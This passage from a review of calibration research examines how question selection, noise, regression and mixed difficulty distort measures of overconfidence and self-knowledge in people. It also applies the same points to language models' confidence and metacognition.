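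Students in two studies were overconfident when predicting real-world events and slightly underconfident when predicting their own opinions. In the first study, 111 students predicted twelve events of the next two weeks, such as whether the San Francisco 49ers would win or tie their next two games. Their mean confidence was 77% and their accuracy 62%. In the second, 60 students predicted which side they would take on political and social questions a couple of months later, with 81% confidence and 87% accuracy. Tversky and Griffin attribute this underconfidence to people having a lot of evidence about themselves and giving it too little weight. The evidence is only suggestive, because accuracy was below the 75% line in the first study and above it in the second, so any other cause of the hard-easy effect would produce the same result.

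Tversky and Griffin chose future events to avoid the trick questions that critics had complained about. An experimenter cannot pick future events for their surprising answers, but the twelve events were still not a random sample. One upset in a football game would have lowered the accuracy of every student who bet on the favourite.

### How a hard-easy effect can arise without a bias

Juslin and colleagues describe several ways in which ordinary noise and statistical effects can produce a hard-easy effect, even in people with no bias towards overconfidence in their reasoning.

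Random error in reported confidence can look like miscalibration because the scale has ends. Suppose a woman's private confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the figure she writes down is 10 points too high half the time and 10 points too low the other half, except that she cannot write less than 50% or more than 100%. When she is guessing, she writes 50% or 60%, averaging 55%, and is right half the time. When she is certain, she writes 90% or 100%, averaging 95%, and is always right. When her private confidence is 75%, she writes 65% or 85%, and the errors cancel out. She will therefore look 5 points overconfident on a set of pure guesses and 5 points underconfident on a set of things she knows. The switch from overconfidence to underconfidence comes at 75%, where Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also found it.

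Juslin and colleagues used almost 40,000 answers collected in their laboratory to estimate the variance of this noise at .02, a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. According to their model, noise of this size would by itself produce 6 points of overconfidence on a set of questions where people get half the answers right, and 6 points of underconfidence where they get everything right.

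The same mechanism may explain some other examples of the effect. *Individual differences in overconfidence*, a recent paper on measuring the trait, mentions that people underestimate the chance of surviving influenza and overestimate the chance of being injured in a terrorist attack. The first probability is close to 100% and the second is close to 0%, so there is far more room to underestimate the first and overestimate the second than the reverse.

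To look for a hard-easy effect, researchers plot overconfidence against the proportion correct. But overconfidence is calculated by subtracting the proportion correct from average confidence, so luck in answering affects both. Suppose a man takes two tests of 20 questions, has a 75% chance of getting each question right, and gives 75% confidence every time. By chance, he gets 16 right on one test and 14 on the other. He appears to be 5 percentage points underconfident on the "easy" test and 5 points overconfident on the "hard" one, though the tests were equally hard and he was calibrated on both.

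Testing many people does not solve this problem if they all answer the same questions. If the sample of questions happens to include unusually many on which a common cue fails, everyone who uses that cue does badly.

Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, later showed how general the problem is. Across a series of tests,

cov(accuracy, overconfidence) = cov(accuracy, mean confidence) − var(accuracy)

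A negative result is a hard-easy effect, and the result is always negative if mean confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does. Merkle found that this condition holds in almost all realistic cases. Even someone who is perfectly calibrated on every question will show the effect, because her score on each test differs from her mean confidence only by luck, and good luck raises her score and lowers her measured overconfidence by the same amount. An undergraduate who rushes through a 45-minute experiment in three minutes, giving confidence figures unrelated to the questions, will also show it. Merkle concludes that finding a hard-easy effect gives no information about how people arrive at their confidence.

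Luck in test scores can produce this effect even when a person is perfectly calibrated, but the size of the effect can still be informative. Suppose that true accuracy varies from test to test around 75%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that all the questions within a test are equally hard. If each test has 50 questions, the slope of overconfidence against score should be about −0.26 for a perfectly calibrated person, so scoring 10 points higher on a test goes with about 2.6 points less overconfidence. With 500 questions per test, luck affects the score much less, and the slope should be only about −0.03. A steep slope on long tests would therefore need an explanation other than luck.

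**Regression.** Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu pointed out another effect of noise in *Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence* (1994). Suppose a person gives 200 answers. She is privately 60% sure of half of them and 80% sure of the rest, and both figures are exactly right. She then writes down a figure that is 10 points too high or too low, equally often. The results are:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Proportion right |
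|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| 70% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% |

She never felt 90% sure of anything. Every 90% figure comes from an answer where noise happened to raise her stated confidence, so the bottom row makes her look overconfident when she feels sure. Her mean confidence over all 200 answers is 70%, the same as her accuracy.

Harvey (1997) objected in *Confidence in judgment* that people who explain overconfidence as a regression effect seem to use "overconfidence" to mean something quite different from what cognitive psychologists had set out to explain. The example partly supports his objection, because noise of this kind changes the pattern across levels of confidence but does not produce the result found on the old quizzes, where mean confidence was higher than accuracy.

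Regression can also produce a hard-easy effect across whole subjects, even when luck plays no part in the scores, as long as confidence and accuracy are imperfectly correlated. Suppose someone's true accuracy on four subjects is 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and her mean confidence on them is 70%, 65%, 85% and 80%. Both average 75%. She is 10 points overconfident on the hardest subject and 10 points underconfident on the easiest, and would be again if she retook the tests.

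Juslin and colleagues accept that this effect is more genuine than the others, but doubt that it reflects a bias in how people process information. If overconfidence came from searching memory for evidence in favour of one's answer, they ask, why would people start searching for evidence against it once a set was easy enough for them to get more than 75% right? That is a fair question about the psychology, but whatever the cause, anyone who relies on this person's judgment about her hardest subject still has to deal with 10 points of overconfidence.

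### The review of 130 samples

Griffin and Tversky's objection was hard to answer with only two sets of questions to compare. By June 1998, there were enough studies for Juslin and colleagues to compare 95 selected samples of questions with 35 representative ones, each answered by different people. All the studies used two-choice general-knowledge questions and a confidence scale from 50% to 100%. A sample counted as representative only if the study explicitly reported drawing the questions at random from a defined population, and all other samples counted as selected. Some of the selected samples may therefore have been close to representative, which would make the difference between the groups look smaller than it is.

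| | Selected | Representative |
|---|---|---|
| Number of samples | 95 | 35 |
| Mean confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Proportion correct | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence | +9 points | +1 point |
| Average bias, ignoring its direction | 10 points | 3 points |
| Overconfidence with proportion correct matched at 65% | +10 points (29 samples) | +5 points (12 samples) |

Mean confidence was the same in both groups and only accuracy differed, as the theory of probabilistic mental models predicts. On the representative samples, the bias was small even when its direction is ignored, so the average bias of 1 point is not just the result of large errors cancelling out.

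The last row addresses Griffin and Tversky's argument about difficulty. Twelve of the representative samples were hard, with fewer than 70% of answers correct. Juslin and colleagues compared these with all the selected samples that had the same proportion correct to two decimal places. People were twice as overconfident on the selected samples, and the margins of error (±2 points) do not overlap, so difficulty alone cannot explain the difference.

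By these figures, mean confidence was about 75% on the selected samples in this comparison and 70% on the representative ones, although people did equally well on both. A plausible reason is that people can often tell when they know little about a subject and lower their confidence somewhat, but have no such warning when a question writer has filled a set on a familiar subject with exceptions.

The comparison still has weaknesses. It is based on twelve representative samples, and 17 of the 35 samples in the whole review came from Juslin's laboratory in Uppsala, which had helped develop the theory. Swedes were also more common in the representative studies and Americans in the selected ones, but the difference between selected and representative questions was significant both inside and outside Sweden. Because the studies differed in many other ways, Juslin and colleagues advise caution about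 causal conclusions.

In the noise model, the ends of the scale alone would produce about 2.5 points of overconfidence at 65% correct, about half of the 5 points found on hard representative samples. Some of the rest could be luck in the draw of questions, since selecting samples with low scores also selects unlucky ones. Together, these effects would leave little for a bias to explain, but the estimates are rough and compatible with a modest bias.

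### Correcting the slope

Both groups of samples showed a clear hard-easy effect. For each 10-point increase in accuracy, overconfidence was about 7 points lower in the selected samples and about 5 points lower in the representative samples. Juslin and colleagues then tried to remove the effects of the ends of the scale and of chance variation in the scores, but they could do this only for the 17 samples from their own laboratory.

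To remove the luck, they used a method from Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999), in *Overconfidence*. A researcher divides the questions into two halves, then uses one half to estimate how hard the set is and the other to measure overconfidence. If the man in the earlier example was lucky on the first half, the test will look easy, but that luck will not affect the overconfidence measured on the second half. Any hard-easy effect that remains must have another cause.

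| Samples | Slope, with 95% margin | Variation in overconfidence explained by accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 95 selected, uncorrected | −0.72 ± 0.10 | 70% |
| 35 representative, uncorrected | −0.53 ± 0.15 | 58% |
| 17 representative from Uppsala, uncorrected | −0.63 ± 0.31 | 51% |
| The same 17, corrected for the ends of the scale | −0.41 ± 0.31 | 31% |
| The same 17, corrected for luck in the scores | −0.42 ± 0.27 | 23% |
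| The same 17, with both corrections | −0.20 ± 0.27 | 6% |

After both corrections, the line predicts 3 points of overconfidence when people get half the questions right and 6 points of underconfidence when they get them all right. Juslin and colleagues conclude that the corrections almost eliminated the hard-easy effect.

That conclusion is stronger than the data support. The final slope could lie anywhere between about −0.47 and +0.07, so the results are compatible with no effect, but also with one nearly as large as the uncorrected slope across all the representative samples. The true margin is probably wider, because Juslin and colleagues used each half of the questions once to measure difficulty and once to measure overconfidence, which turned 17 samples into 34 data points that are not independent. They also acknowledge that each correction rests on assumptions that are hard to check,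 and that errors may build up when corrections are applied in sequence. Still, the results show that much of the raw slope comes from how researchers measure it, so an uncorrected graph of overconfidence against accuracy is poor evidence of how strongly difficulty affects confidence.

Klayman and colleagues' own experiments support this. Once they had split the questions, they no longer found a significant hard-easy effect across eight subjects. But they still found overconfidence, and how much they found depended on several other things:

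- **The form of the question.** There was little general overconfidence on two-choice questions but a lot when people gave ranges, for example two figures between which they were 90% sure the answer lay. Moore and Healy report that such 90% ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.
- **The subject.** People were more overconfident about some subjects than others, and the differences did not follow difficulty.
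- **The person.** Some people were consistently more overconfident than others.

These results are hard to explain by a single cause of overconfidence. If overconfidence varies by subject and not by difficulty, two equally hard sets of questions can give different results, and adjusting a score for difficulty will not make up for an unrepresentative choice of subjects. The large effect of using ranges also shows that someone who is well calibrated on two-choice questions may not be well calibrated in general. Juslin and two colleagues argued in 1999 that noise, which affects ranges differently from two-choice answers, accounts for most of the difference between the formats. They also found a modest real bias, in which people stay too close to their first guess.

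### What remains of each explanation

Question selection has held up best as an explanation of the old quiz results. Difficulty and noise can each produce overconfidence on a hard set, but neither explains why people were 5 points more overconfident on selected samples than on equally hard representative ones. Juslin and colleagues add that this difference does not confirm the details of the theory of probabilistic mental models, such as the assumption that people learn cue validities automatically and without effort. A different theory could predict the same difference if it also assumed that people base their confidence on how things usually are.

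They also say that their results, if correct, refute the theory of strength and weight. The results would refute it only as an explanation of the hard-easy effect on general-knowledge questions. Correcting the slope of a graph doesn't change the result of the coin experiments, in which students gave a median probability of 60% to something that was 88% likely. Random noise in how people use the scale is unlikely to move a median by 28 points in the middle of the scale. The theory may well describe how people judge statistical evidence, even if it explains little about how they answer general-knowledge questions, such as those about the sizes of cities.

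Researchers also still disagree about whether overconfidence is an error. *Overconfidence in Overconfidence* (Dorst, 2020) points out that calibration studies measure how confident people are and how often they are right, but then draw conclusions about how confident they should have been, which is a different question. Suppose an urn holds 60 coins with two heads and 40 with two tails, and someone will draw one coin and toss it 100 times. The rational confidence that each toss will land heads is 60%. But the coin will land heads either every time or never, so a rational person will be either 40 points underconfident or 60 points overconfident on this test.

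When test questions all concern a single subject, one false belief can cause many wrong answers. For example, if someone has good reason to believe that richer states have higher turnout, but the belief is false, she will get many questions about turnout wrong. Adding more questions of the same kind will not average out her mistake. A test that covers many unrelated subjects is less exposed to this problem.

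Dorst adds that secretly removing the true claims from a test can make any rational person look overconfident, much as adversarial filtering can make a calibrated model look overconfident. A rational person should expect to be calibrated on a test as she understands it, but a researcher who knows how the questions were chosen may have good reason to expect otherwise. Dorst argues that we should expect a hard-easy effect even from people who reason perfectly. He therefore proposes that researchers work out how a rational person would score on a given test before comparing real people with that standard.

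This is a good objection to calling people irrational on the basis of a quiz, but perhaps they could have done better with what they knew. *Known Unknowns* (2015) provides some evidence that they could. In its first experiment, people who thought more about what they didn't know while answering two-choice trivia questions were less overconfident. In two more, asking people to list such unknowns before giving their confidence reduced overconfidence substantially, and by more than the older method of asking them to consider the alternative answer.

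Listing unknowns lowered confidence selectively, in the subject areas where people had been overconfident. A reduction in measured overconfidence alone would prove little, because any exercise that makes people less confident will produce one on a set where they are overconfident. But we would not expect the selective pattern from the limits of the confidence scale or from chance variation in the scores. It suggests that at least part of the overconfidence came from people failing to consider gaps in their knowledge that they could name when asked.

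## Expert, eyewitness and comparative judgments

Almost all the participants in these studies answered general-knowledge questions. Researchers have also had to revise their conclusions about self-assessment after studying professionals at work, witnesses to crimes, and people comparing themselves with others, but in those cases other things usually changed along with the choice of tasks.

### Weather forecasters and physicians

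The US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities nationwide in 1965. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) concluded from this programme and from experiments that forecasters can give reliable probabilities (the meteorologists' term for calibrated) for rain and for the day's highest and lowest temperatures. The success with temperature is more surprising, because people were very overconfident when they gave ranges in Klayman and colleagues' experiments. Forecasters also gave ranges in an earlier experiment, reported in *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974), along with the probability that the temperature would fall inside them.

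Studies of how well other experts assign probabilities have had mixed results, with physicians a standard example of overconfidence. Differences in how representative the tasks are can't fully explain this. A forecaster who gives a chance of rain every day and a doctor who gives a chance of pneumonia for every coughing patient are both doing their ordinary work, and no question writer has selected surprising cases for either.

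Feedback is a more plausible explanation. The forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, whether she gave it a 10% chance or a 90% chance. A doctor who only X-rays the patients she strongly suspects are ill never learns how many of the others were. But the two jobs differ in too many other ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of feedback. For example, a doctor may overstate the chance of a dangerous illness because missing it is worse than ordering a needless X-ray.

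Difficulty could also contribute, through the hard-easy effect and its statistical sources, but people can still be calibrated on a hard task. For example, even a forecaster with no skill can be calibrated by giving their town's average chance of rain every day.

Another possibility is that experts neglect base rates, or how common something is before anyone looks at the particular case. *The Calibration of Expert Judgment* (Koehler, Brenner and Griffin, 2012) examines more broadly whether biases found in the laboratory also affect experts outside it. Suppose a pattern of symptoms appears in 80% of coughing patients who have pneumonia and in 10% of those who don't. On a hospital ward where half the coughing patients have pneumonia, a patient with this pattern has an 89% chance of having pneumonia. In a walk-in clinic where only one in twenty has it, the chance is 30%. A doctor who trained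 on the ward and still says 89% in the clinic will be 59 points overconfident.

This last explanation does concern representativeness in the strict sense, because the task population has changed. The doctor really was well calibrated on the ward, but that was a poor guide to her calibration in the clinic.

### Eyewitnesses

American courts have increasingly told juries to put little weight on an eyewitness's confidence. New Jersey's instructions call it "generally an unreliable indicator of accuracy". The courts had good reason to worry about mistaken eyewitnesses, who had played a part in over 70% of the 349 convictions that DNA tests had overturned by 2016. But Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, argue that discounting confidence is the wrong lesson to draw from the research.

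In a typical experiment, people watch a staged crime and then see a line-up. It contains one suspect and at least five fillers, people who resemble the culprit but who the police know are innocent. In about half the line-ups the suspect is the culprit, and in the rest the suspect is innocent. The witness picks someone or rejects the line-up, then says how confident they are in that decision.

Early researchers measured the correlation between eyewitnesses' confidence and accuracy and usually found values between 0 and .20. A 1995 review found a correlation of .41 among witnesses who had picked someone. But Juslin and two colleagues pointed out in 1996 that the correlation can be low even if calibration is perfect. Suppose 100 witnesses are 60% confident and 60 of them are right, while another 100 are 80% confident and 80 of them are right. The correlation is only .22 even though the witnesses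 are perfectly calibrated.

Researchers then began plotting accuracy at each level of confidence. In a 2006 study by Brewer and Wells, witnesses who picked someone with 90–100% confidence were right 84.9% of the time, and those with 0–20% confidence were right 26.6% of the time. The relationship is strong, though the most confident witnesses still look somewhat overconfident.

Wixted and Wells took one more step, which was to leave out the witnesses who picked a filler. Those witnesses made a mistake, but the police know it and will not charge the filler. A jury only hears from witnesses who picked the suspect, so it needs to know

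accuracy at confidence c = guilty suspects picked / (guilty suspects picked + innocent suspects picked)

where both counts include only picks made with confidence c. Most of the experiments had not designated anyone as the innocent suspect. Wixted and Wells therefore estimated the number of innocent suspects picked by taking all the picks from line-ups without the culprit and dividing by the number of people in a line-up. For six-person line-ups, this turns an accuracy of 84.9% into 97%, and 26.6% into 68%, without any witness having answered differently.

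Across 15 studies with comparable scales, identifications made with 90–100% confidence were correct 97.1% of the time on average, and those made with 0–20% confidence were correct 63.7% of the time. Wixted and Wells also reanalysed three of the older experiments, in which the correlation between confidence and accuracy averaged only .37. Witnesses at the highest level of confidence were right 97.0% of the time, and those at the lowest level 61.4%.

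Better line-ups therefore only partly explain why the old view was overturned. Wixted and Wells write that the newer studies used methods similar to the older ones and differed mainly in their analysis. The biggest change was that researchers went from asking how strongly confidence correlates with accuracy to asking how likely a suspect is to be guilty once a confident witness has picked him.

The high figures, however, apply to fair line-ups, where the suspect doesn't stand out. In one experiment, the culprit had a distinctive feature such as a black eye. Highly confident identifications were about 66% accurate when only the suspect in the line-up had the feature, compared with about 86% when everyone had it or no one visibly did. In another experiment, the most confident witnesses were 80% accurate with biased line-ups and 100% accurate with fair ones. An unfair line-up resembles a misleading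 quiz question because witnesses rely on how much a face looks like the one they remember, and that cue points to the wrong answer.

The figures also apply only to confidence at the first identification. When Jennifer Thompson first picked Ronald Cotton from a set of photographs, she hesitated for nearly five minutes and said, "I think this is the guy." After the police encouraged her, she identified him with certainty at his trial in 1985. Cotton spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. In experiments, a remark such as "Good, you identified the suspect" raises the confidence of mistaken witnesses by about one standard deviation.

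Whether line-up experiments are representative in the strict sense depends on the share of line-ups that contain the culprit. Experimenters usually set this share at 50%, but nobody knows the real figure, and it probably varies between police departments. In a sample of 306 line-ups from Northern California in which a witness picked someone, the police had no earlier evidence against the suspect in 40%.

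Wixted and Wells calculated that if 35% of the suspects in one experiment with fair line-ups were guilty, confident witnesses would still be about 90% accurate, but unsure ones would be only 63% accurate. By the same calculation, the 97.1% average from the 15 studies would fall to 79% if only one suspect in ten were guilty.

A field study in Houston suggests that confident witnesses can be accurate in real cases. They picked the suspect 72 times and a filler 17 times. Since a fair six-person line-up has five fillers for each suspect, 17 picks of fillers imply about three mistaken picks of innocent suspects, which leaves 69 of the 72 (96%) correct. This rough estimate depends on the line-ups having been fair, and the 30 that the researchers checked were fair on average.

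Critics accept that low initial confidence is a warning sign but think some researchers have overstated the reliability of high confidence. Wixted and Wells cited the legal scholar Brandon Garrett's work on DNA exonerations to support the claim that most of the misidentified people were first picked out with low confidence, but Garrett disagrees. In *Convicting with confidence?*, Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020) explain that a witness testified to having been unsure at first in only 34 of the 161 trials Garrett studied. The police recorded the whole identification procedure in only four of the cases, so for most of them nobody knows how confident the witness originally was.

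Berkowitz and colleagues also point out that a witness's memory can be contaminated before the first line-up, for example by a mugshot in a newspaper. People who are bad at recognising faces were right only about 60% of the time when they were 100% confident. An average of 97% can hide such a group, much as an average over a question set can hide the misleading questions.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find* describes a commentary that leans toward the opposite view. Its three authors think that confidence can indicate accuracy even when the procedure is flawed, and that it may be more informative to a jury than the quality of the procedure. Both sides can be partly right. In an unfair line-up, confident witnesses may still be more accurate than hesitant ones, so confidence keeps some discrimination.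 But a jury that takes their confidence to mean 97% accuracy could be badly wrong.

### Rating a score and rating a rank

Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, argue that researchers have used one word for three things:

- **Overestimation** is thinking you did better than you did, such as believing you got five answers right when you got three.
- **Overplacement** is thinking you did better compared with other people than you did.
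- **Overprecision** is being too sure that your belief is accurate, for instance by giving ranges that are too narrow.

Confidence in a single two-choice answer can't distinguish overestimation from overprecision, because anyone who is too sure of being right is also overrating their performance. To separate the two, Moore and Healy had 82 students take 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each. After each quiz, the students gave a probability for every score from 0 to 10, first for themselves and then for a randomly chosen earlier participant. Moore and Healy calculated overplacement by subtracting the students' actual lead over the other person from the lead they believed they had.

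| Quizzes | Average score | Average estimate of own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

On the hard quizzes, students overestimated their scores but thought they had done worse than others. On the easy quizzes, they underestimated their scores but thought they had done better than others. A researcher who used only hard quizzes could report that people overrate or underrate themselves, depending on whether she asked about scores or ranks.

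Moore and Healy explain this without appealing to vanity. After a quiz, a student has a rough impression of how she did, and she combines it with what she expected beforehand:

estimate of own score = w · expectation + (1 − w) · impression

estimate of others' scores = v · expectation + (1 − v) · impression

The weights w and v lie between 0 and 1. She knows less about other people than about herself, so v is larger than w. Suppose she expected 5 out of 10, the quiz was very hard, and she has the correct impression that she got 1. If w is 0.2 and v is 0.5, she will estimate 1.8 for herself and 3 for other people. If the others also averaged 1, she has overrated her score by 0.8 points and underrated her standing by 1.2. If she and the others had all scored 9 on an easy quiz, the same weights would give estimates of 8.2 and 7, so she would underrate her score and overrate her standing.

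The same pattern appears outside quizzes, in estimates of health risk. Women greatly overestimate their chance of getting breast cancer but think they are at less risk than other women. In one study, students gave themselves an average chance of only 6% of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon, although the topic would have been just as obscure to the opponent.

Overprecision was less sensitive to difficulty. For each student, the researchers took the range of scores whose total stated probability was closest to 90%. These ranges covered 90.5% of the stated probability on average but contained the true score only 73.1% of the time, and students were too sure at every level of difficulty. The ranges contained the true score more often when students gave their estimates after taking the quiz (85.6%) than before it (55.1%). Moore and Healy admit that their theory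 does little to explain why people are overprecise.

The students learned their own score and the other person's after every quiz, but their estimates of their own scores did not steadily improve over the 18 quizzes. Feedback evidently doesn't always make people as well calibrated as weather forecasters. One likely reason is that the students could not tell from earlier results how hard the next quiz would be.

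In this experiment, Moore and Healy varied the difficulty and the question asked. They deliberately avoided representative sampling because a random draw would have mixed easy and hard questions, which they wanted to keep apart. They also suggest that random draws reduce overconfidence partly because they include some very easy questions. That may partly explain the German city results, but it doesn't explain the difference that Juslin and colleagues found between selected and representative sets with the same accuracy.

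### Whether the unskilled judge themselves worst

Difficulty also affects a popular claim about who judges their own rank worst. Kruger and Dunning (1999) tested people on humour, grammar and logic. Those in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning explained this gap by arguing that people who lack a skill also lack the ability to notice their mistakes.

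According to the magazine Discover, a later paper by Burson, Larrick and Klayman (2006), *Skilled or Unskilled, but Still Unaware of It*, found that people at all levels are poor judges of their own skill and that skilled people sometimes judge it less accurately than novices do. Task difficulty can make skilled people less accurate even if skill has no effect on self-knowledge. Suppose a task seems easy and everyone guesses that they are at the 62nd percentile. Someone at the 12th percentile is then 50 points too high, and someone at the 88th is only 26 points too low. If a harder task leads everyone to guess the 38th percentile instead, the skilled person is 50 points too low and the unskilled person is 26 points too high.

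This example is deliberately extreme, since real people have some idea of how good they are, but it shows that a large error among the worst performers on one task is weak evidence that they lack self-knowledge. Kruger and Dunning had other evidence, including analyses that linked the errors to a poorer ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Simons's *Unskilled and optimistic* accepts that task difficulty and regression to the mean can both contribute to the gap between good and poor performers. His study found that people can know their relative skill and still make overconfident predictions about their performance.

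## Mixed difficulty and apparent self-knowledge

Kruger and Dunning also examined discrimination, which AUROC measures. Unlike calibration, AUROC isn't affected by a constant error in confidence, but mixing easy and hard tasks can raise it a lot.

Suppose a model can tell easy questions from hard ones and knows nothing else about its chances. It gives every easy question 90% confidence and gets 95% of them right. It gives every hard question 50% confidence and gets 20% right. On a set with 100 of each, it has 115 right answers and 85 wrong ones, which make 9,775 pairs of a right answer and a wrong one. The right answer has the higher confidence in 7,600 of these pairs, and the two tie in 2,075, so

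AUROC = (7,600 + ½ · 2,075) / 9,775 ≈ .88

Within either kind of question the confidence never varies, so AUROC is .50. Other mixtures give other scores:

| Questions in the set | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Only easy, or only hard | .50 |
| Nine easy for every hard one | .81 |
| Equal numbers | .88 |
| Nine hard for every easy one | .67 |
| Equal numbers, but with accuracies of 70% and 50% | .60 |

Correcting the model's figures to 95% and 20% would make it perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC on the equal mixture would still be .88. A teacher who had marked a few hundred of the model's answers could give the same figures just from reading the questions.

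This may be all a user needs. If her questions are a similar mixture, the model's confidence will help her decide which ones to give it. The score is misleading only when it is taken as evidence that the model knows its own abilities, or compared with a score from a set with a different range of difficulty. For instance, *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports an AUROC of .891 on a set of medical questions where accuracy was 80.8% and .781 on one where it was 72.2%. On a third set, where accuracy was 14.8%, confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones.

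The paper attributes this to difficulty. Another possible reason is that when every question looks hard, a model that relies on apparent difficulty has little basis for being more confident in some answers than in others. That can't fully explain the result, because a lack of variation in difficulty would only lower the AUROC to .50, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored .408 on the hardest set. Unless the result is noise, something about those questions made the model more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

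### Varying the difficulty for people

Psychologists found the same problem in research on metacognitive ability, their term for discrimination in people. Rahnev and Fleming (2019) describe an extreme case in *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability*. A participant has to spot a pattern that is invisible on half the trials and obvious on the rest. She guesses on the invisible trials, gets 75% right overall, and is confident only when she can see the pattern. Her AUROC is .83, and every other participant gets the same score regardless of their insight.

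Rahnev and Fleming then reanalysed a real experiment with 31 participants. In each trial, a participant saw two brief displays of striped patches, said which display contained a patch with higher contrast than the others, and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. The program adjusted the contrast to hold everyone's accuracy near 71%, so each person saw a range of contrasts. The researchers calculated metacognitive ability first from trials at each person's most common contrast, then with the two neighbouring contrasts included, and finally from all 500 trials.

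People were about equally accurate in all three analyses, but the AUROC of their confidence was .034 higher when measured across all contrasts than at a single contrast. Four other measures of metacognitive ability also rose. The inflation was larger for people who had seen a wider range of contrasts, with correlations between .42 and .50.

The increase of .034 is small, but the program had kept the contrasts fairly close together. The effect could be much larger in AI benchmarks, because they often include some questions that nearly every model gets right and others that nearly every model gets wrong.

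One of the measures that rose, metacognitive efficiency, is meant to make comparisons between people fair. Psychologists calculate it by dividing meta-d′ by d′. d′ measures how well someone does the task itself, while meta-d′, which they estimate from confidence ratings, is the d′ that a person with perfect insight would need to produce those ratings. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) argues that judging a model's discrimination as good or poor requires taking its skill at the task into account, and calls meta-d′ the gold standard. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) measures metacognitive efficiency in four small models on two sets of factual questions.

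The ratio corrects for skill but not for mixed difficulty. In Rahnev and Fleming's data, it was 0.18 higher when calculated across all contrast levels than at a single level, so a high ratio on a varied set of trivia questions is weak evidence of self-knowledge. Rahnev and Fleming recommend using one level of difficulty, or calculating a score at each level and averaging the scores.

### Asking one question many times

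Researchers can hold difficulty constant by asking a model the same question repeatedly. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, did this with five models on competition mathematics and science questions. They measured certainty as the model's token probabilities, averaged over each response. For all five models, certainty was better at separating questions the model usually got right from those it usually got wrong than at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. The certainty of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was close to useless for separating right from wrong answers to the same question, while that of Google's Gemma 4-E4B did comparatively well at both tasks.

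Certainty early in a response reflected how hard the question was. Information about whether that particular answer was right was weaker and came mostly near the end. Zhou and colleagues used early certainty to decide how many answers to generate and late certainty to weight the answers in a vote. This gave slightly higher accuracy than a simple vote among 256 answers, with less than a fifth of the computation. An estimate of difficulty can therefore be useful even if it involves no self-knowledge.

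Repeating one question is a strict test of whether a model's confidence separates its correct attempts from its incorrect ones, but it misses another kind of self-knowledge. Suppose a model is unusually bad at Portuguese history, which other models handle well, and its confidence on that topic is accordingly lower. This lower confidence reflects self-knowledge, but if the model gives the same figure each time a question is repeated, its AUROC on that question will be .50. Researchers need to compare models with each other to detect this kind of self-knowledge.

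### A sense of difficulty shared by twenty models

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, compared 20 models, including Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used six benchmarks covering general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming, with between 421 and 1,000 items from each. Before an attempt, they asked each model whether it could answer without some extra material, such as a Wikipedia passage. When a model succeeded with the material, they also asked whether it could have succeeded without it, except on the law benchmark. The models had to answer yes or no.

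Two models can rank questions similarly by difficulty and still give different answers because one answers yes more readily. To account for this, Moran and Whiting assumed that each model has an underlying degree of confidence and answers yes when it exceeds that model's threshold. They then estimated how closely the models' underlying confidence matched. On general knowledge, a single shared ranking of the questions accounted for about 55% of the variation. The method's assumptions failed on mathematics and programming, so Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

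Moran and Whiting compared models in pairs to look for knowledge that the models didn't share. On some questions, model A predicts that it can answer and model B predicts that it can't, and on others the reverse. If these predictions reflect each model's own strengths, A should tend to do better on the first set and B on the second. Moran and Whiting measured this tendency with a correlation, where 0 means no tendency and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation averaged .037 on general knowledge and .025 on olympiad mathematics.

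These values were slightly above chance, but small positive values can arise without self-knowledge. A weak model that answers no every time will be less confident than a strong model on the questions where it does worse, even though its answer doesn't depend on the question. When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar overall accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every benchmark except MATH, a set of mathematics problems.

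On MATH, the relationship came from pairs in which only one model was a reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before answering. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often just solved it. Moran and Whiting don't count this as individuated metacognition, which they define as judging an ability without using it. That makes sense in a study of introspection, but a user who wants a reliable forecast may not care how the model made it.

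They also asked one or two typical models on each benchmark the same yes/no question 20 times, and compared the share of yeses with the average answer of all the models. The average predicted the model's success better in six of seven cases. On MATH, for example, GPT-4o's own answers had an AUROC of .630 and the average had .742. But averaging many judgments removes noise, so the average could predict better even if every model had some private knowledge. This weakens the evidence against self-knowledge. A better test would be whether adding the model's own answers to the average improves the prediction.

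On general knowledge questions, the correlation between how confident the models were about a question and how well they did on it was .59. It fell to .23 after Moran and Whiting removed questions on which more than 90% or fewer than 10% of the models were confident or correct. They take this to mean that the models' shared sense of difficulty works mainly at the extremes. But removing the easiest and hardest questions would lower the correlation even if the models judged the remaining ones just as accurately, for the same reason that AUROC falls when difficulty varies less.

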